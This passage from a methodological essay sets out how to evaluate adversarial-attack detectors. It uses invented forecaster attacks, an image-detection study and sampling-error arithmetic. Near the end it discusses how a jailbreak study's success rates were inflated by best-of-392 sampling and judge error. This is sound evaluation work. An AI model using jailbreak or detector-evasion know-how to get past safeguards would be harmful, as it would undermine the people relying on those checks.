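Researchers agree less about adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and think tests without adaptive attacks are of very limited use. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, reply that researchers often give attackers access they would be unlikely to have. They discuss an attack by a hospital employee who opens a patient's record and requests other records to hide it. When the attacker knew the whole access log, 77%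 of the target requests and 100% of the covering requests succeeded. With partial knowledge, these rates fell to 70% and 25%. It would help both sides to state what the attacker knew and to test more than one level of knowledge.

### Two invented attacks on one forecaster

In this invented test, a forecaster makes 10,000 forecasts, and the attacker alters the input to 1,000 of them. The clean RMSE is 0.10 on both the attacked and the unattacked steps. An attack counts as harmful if it adds more than 0.10 to a forecast's absolute error. The detector is equally likely to flag harmful and harmless attacks. Neither attack is adaptive.

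| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE on attacked steps, without → with the attack | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.10 → 0.20 |
| RMSE over the whole series, without → with the attack | 0.10 → 0.134 | 0.10 → 0.114 |
| Harmful steps at 5% FPR: flagged / unflagged | 420 / 280 | 20 / 380 |
| Harmless steps at 5% FPR: flagged / unflagged | 180 / 120 | 30 / 570 |
| Recall at 5% FPR / 1% FPR | 0.60 / 0.35 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
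| Joint success rate at 5% FPR / 1% FPR | 28% / 46% | 38% / 40% |
| Undetected excess squared error per attacked step at 5% FPR / 1% FPR | 0.032 / 0.052 | 0.029 / 0.030 |
| Precision at 5% FPR, if 1 in 10 / 1 in 1,000 steps is attacked | 57% / 1.2% | 10% / 0.1% |
| F1 at 5% FPR (flagging everything: 0.18) | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Recall on the positive control at 5% FPR | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A table with only the RMSE and F1 would show that A does more damage and B is harder to detect, but not which attack an operator should worry about more. B has the higher joint success rate at an FPR of 5%, and A has the higher rate at 1%. A does more undetected damage at both FPRs because each of its successes does more damage.

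B's recall equals the FPR, so the detector flags attacked steps no more often than clean ones. It does catch the crude change in the positive control, so the low recall isn't because the detector is broken.

### What an alarm does

If an alarm only discards the input that triggered it, attack A does slightly more damage than attack B. A adds 0.30² − 0.10² = 0.08 to the squared error of an average attacked step, and the detector misses 40% of those steps, so the average added error after discarding is 0.032 per attacked step. B adds 0.03 and the detector misses 95% of its steps, so its average is 0.0285.

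These figures are based on the assumption that the detector is equally likely to flag a step however much damage the attack does there. Without this assumption, A's undetected damage could be anything from 0 to 0.08 per attacked step, depending on whether the detector catches the damaging steps. Researchers should therefore measure undetected damage directly instead of multiplying two averages.

If the first true alarm ends the attack, B does far more damage. When each attacked step has the same, independent chance R of being flagged, the expected number of missed steps before the first alarm is

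(1 − R) / R

This is 0.67 steps for A and 19 for B. Multiplying by the damage per step gives an expected total damage of 0.05 for A and 0.57 for B.

Independence between steps is a strong assumption, because consecutive inputs to a forecaster are usually similar. If the detector has a 60% chance of flagging every step of attack A and a 40% chance of flagging none, its average recall is still 0.60, but the expected total is 0.4 × 1,000 × 0.08, or 32, instead of 0.05. Researchers can check for this dependence by repeating the whole attack many times and recording when the first alarm comes.

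The ranking changes again if an alarm only alerts an operator who needs time to respond. In the last row of this table, the attack continues for 60 attacked steps after the first alarm, and the system keeps using the flagged inputs.

| What an alarm does | Expected total damage, A | Expected total damage, B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 30 |
| Discards one input | 32 | 28.5 |
| Discards the input and ends the attack | 0.05 | 0.57 |
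| Ends the attack 60 attacked steps later | 4.9 | 2.4 |

When the response is delayed, A does more damage than B if the delay is at least ten attacked steps, and B does more if it is shorter. F1 and joint success cannot capture this difference because both treat each input separately.

Discarding inputs also adds error, since the system still needs a forecast. If it uses a simple backup with an RMSE of 0.15, each use adds 0.0125 to the squared error. Against B, the detector flags 50 attacked and 450 clean steps, so the backup adds 6.25. The total is then 34.75, compared with 30 without a detector.

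To end the attack, the operator must also recognise a true alarm. Only 10% of the alarms during B are true, and an operator who has seen many false ones may dismiss a true one. If the operator recognises only half of the true alarms and the system keeps using the dismissed inputs, the expected total for B roughly doubles, to 1.17.

Some alarms may come before an attack does any damage. Eykholt and colleagues argue that attackers usually have to study a model first, often by sending it many unusual queries, and that simple detection methods can stop existing attacks at that stage. They add that a defence may still give people time to respond even if it can't stop every attack. An evaluation that starts with the finished attack doesn't measure these benefits of early detection.

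An evaluation must therefore state what happens after an alarm. If the researchers don't know, they can calculate the damage for several plausible responses, as in the table above.

### Damage and recall as the attack gets stronger

A and B also differ in strength, so comparing them at one setting each does not show which method is harder to detect when both do the same damage. The next table shows invented results for A at four strengths, all at an FPR of 5%.

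| RMSE on attacked steps | Recall | Undetected damage per attacked step, if an alarm discards one input | Expected total damage, if the first alarm ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.032 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

At an RMSE of 0.20, the detector's recall is 0.20 on A and 0.05 on B, so B is harder to detect at equal damage. The best attack strength also depends on what an alarm does. Of these four settings, the one with an RMSE of 0.30 does the most undetected damage if an alarm only discards the input, and the one with an RMSE of 0.15 does the most if the first alarm ends the attack.

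Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting a similar curve, with attack success against the size of the change the attacker may make, partly to test the attack. Success should rise as larger changes are allowed, and should reach 100% when there is no limit. If it doesn't, the researchers are probably running the attack incorrectly, and a low success rate is not evidence of a good defence.

### End-to-end accuracy in a recent image study

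*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) reports many of the entries listed above for a new image detector. The detector compares an image's nearest neighbours in two representations. One is the classifier's internal description of the image. The other is a version of the image with each pixel value rounded up or down to a nearby prime number, according to a secret key. An attack tends to affect the two representations differently, and the detector checks for this mismatch.

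As well as F1 and AUC, Kaul and colleagues report end-to-end accuracy:

(attacked images flagged + clean images passed and correctly classified) / all images

On 1,000 PGD-attacked and 1,000 clean images from CIFAR-10, the detector labelled 97.8% correctly, and end-to-end accuracy was 94.8%. The 3-point difference comes from clean images that the detector passed but the classifier got wrong. F1 and AUC don't count these mistakes, which matter to anyone using the classifier.

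End-to-end accuracy counts every unflagged attack as a failure, even if the classifier gives the right answer, so it doesn't give the joint success rate. It also depends on the share of images that are attacked. The Mahalanobis detector, an older method that measures how far an image is from the training data, flagged only 12.5% of images altered by one attack. Its end-to-end accuracy was 48.5% when half the images were attacked, which implies that the system passed and correctly classified 84.5% of clean images. If only 1% of images were attacked, end-to-end accuracy would be about 84%, although the detector would still miss seven attacks in eight.

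Reporting several measures also lets readers check them against each other. The gap between detection accuracy and end-to-end accuracy should stay about the same across attacks, because it comes only from clean images. For the Mahalanobis detector, the gap was between 1.3 and 1.7 points for all 13 attacks. For the new detector, it was between 2.8 and 4.2 points for 11 attacks but 12.5 points for blurred images. A 12.5-point gap would mean 250 misclassified clean images, compared with 56 to 84 for those 11 attacks. Unless the blur test used a different classifier or different clean images, at least one of its two accuracies is probably wrong.

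The flag-everything baseline is necessary because a detector that flags essentially every image can have a higher F1 than one that at least partly separates attacked images from clean ones. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector had a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.66 against all six attacks, so it flagged essentially every image. Feature squeezing, which checks whether smoothing an image changes the prediction, had a lower F1 against three of the attacks (0.52, 0.64 and 0.59). Its AUC on those three was higher, at 0.55, 0.66 and 0.62, compared with 0.49 to 0.50 for the Mahalanobis detector.

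The Mahalanobis detector's listed setting is an FPR of 15% on training data, but its ImageNet results imply an FPR near 100%. A reader who saw only the 15% figure would not know that the threshold had failed.

Readers also need to know which inputs count as positives. Kaul and colleagues conclude that ordinary image noise does not set off their detector, citing a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.96 on noisy images. If the noisy images were the positives, these figures would mean that the detector flagged nearly all of them, contradicting that conclusion. The share of unattacked noisy images that the detector flagged would show whether noise sets it off.

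In the adaptive tests, the detection rate fell as the attacker knew more of the secret key. It was 86.7% when the attacker knew the design but not the key, 76.2% with half the key, and 55.2%, which Kaul and colleagues call near chance, with all of it. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets in a defence if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. The relevant figure is 86.7% if the key meets those conditions and 55.2% if it doesn't.

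### Sampling error

When a threshold is set to give an FPR of 1% on 500 clean inputs, that estimate is based on about five false positives. If the inputs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true FPR runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. For a detector that checks a reading every minute, that is between 5 and 33 false alarms a day. With 10,000 clean inputs, there are about 100 false positives, and the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Estimating an FPR of 0.1% with the same relative precision would take 100,000 clean inputs.

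Time series usually need more data than this because their readings are not independent. Five hundred consecutive minutes cover just over eight hours, and all five false alarms could come from one unusual evening. Researchers should collect clean data over many days and calculate the interval by resampling whole days, not individual minutes.

When recall is low, errors in measuring it can greatly change the estimated damage. If the detector flags 50 of 1,000 independent attacked steps, as in attack B, the interval for recall is about 3.7% to 6.5%, and the expected damage before the first alarm is between 0.43 and 0.77. If it flags 5 of 100, recall is still 5%, but the expected damage could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.8. A joint success rate of 0 is also uncertain. If none of 300 attacks both succeeds and escapes detection, the true rate could still be about 1%.

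*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons, and examines which gaps in the evidence more data can close. More data can narrow a confidence interval, but the interval covers only the attack that the researchers tried, so more data cannot make up for a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, while an attacker may be able to search for that failure directly.

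### When one cost figure is enough

An operator who has to choose a threshold needs to combine damage and false alarms somehow. If D is the damage from a missed attacked step, c is the cost of any alarm, R is recall, f is the FPR and p is the prevalence, the average cost per step is

p × [(1 − R) × D + R × c] + (1 − p) × f × c

For attack A, D is 0.08. If each alarm triggers a switch to the backup forecast, c is 0.0125. The table gives the cost of each threshold at two prevalences.

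| Share of steps attacked | Cost per step at 5% FPR | Cost per step at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.0045 | 0.0058 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00066 | 0.00018 |

The 5% threshold is better when attacks are common, and the 1% threshold is better when they are rare. The two are equally good when about 2.9% of steps are attacked. Carlini and colleagues similarly say of defences in general that even a small loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm.

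A single figure that combines damage and false alarms is justified when it informs a particular decision and the operator can estimate p, D and c before seeing the results. Damage and false alarms must also be in the same unit, which is easy with forecast errors but much harder with a flooded tank and a technician's time. A study written for many operators can't choose p, D and c for all of them, but it can publish R, f and D and give the break-even prevalence for a few values of c. Prevalence may also change if attackers learn that a detector is weak, so a combined figure based on past attacks could soon be out of date.

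### Is this too many numbers?

A paper could put the entries for each attack in a table of about ten rows, as in the invented example. The abstract needs only the added damage, recall at one stated FPR, and the undetected damage under a stated response to alarms.

Researchers could also publish a file with one row per input, giving the clean error, the error under attack, and the detector's score with and without the attack. Readers could then calculate most of the entries, including any that the paper left out. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems with attack success rates are often impossible to correct afterwards unless researchers kept records this detailed.

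Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist blindly, since a useless defence could pass every item on it. Similarly, a complete table for a badly designed attack would still be poor evidence about the detector.

### Comparison with earlier studies

Researchers who need F1 to compare their results with earlier work can still report it as an additional figure. *LeakBoost* (2026), a study of membership inference, reports the full AUC only for this kind of comparison. Its main measures are the TPR at low FPRs and the area under that part of the ROC curve.

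F1 scores from different test sets are often not comparable. If an earlier paper gives precision, recall and prevalence, converting them to TPR and FPR allows a better comparison. If it gives only F1, rerunning the old detector on the new test set is more reliable than comparing the published scores.

Attack success rates have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. They discuss a study of jailbreaks in which one method had a rate of 0.89 and another had 0.31 on the same model. The first method got 392 responses to each harmful request and judged success by the most promising one, while the second got only one response.

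Repeated attempts raise the ASR, but they also give a detector more chances to catch the attack. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of making 392 attempts without an alarm would be about two in a billion. Researchers should therefore count joint success over the whole series of attempts, rather than combine an ASR based on the best of many attempts with a recall measured on single attempts.

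Even with the same number of attempts, two ASRs may differ because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether each attack worked. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here, TPR and FPR describe the judge's mistakes, not the detector's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method. A forecasting study has no such judge, but its joint success rate can similarly change depending on how much added error counts as harmful.
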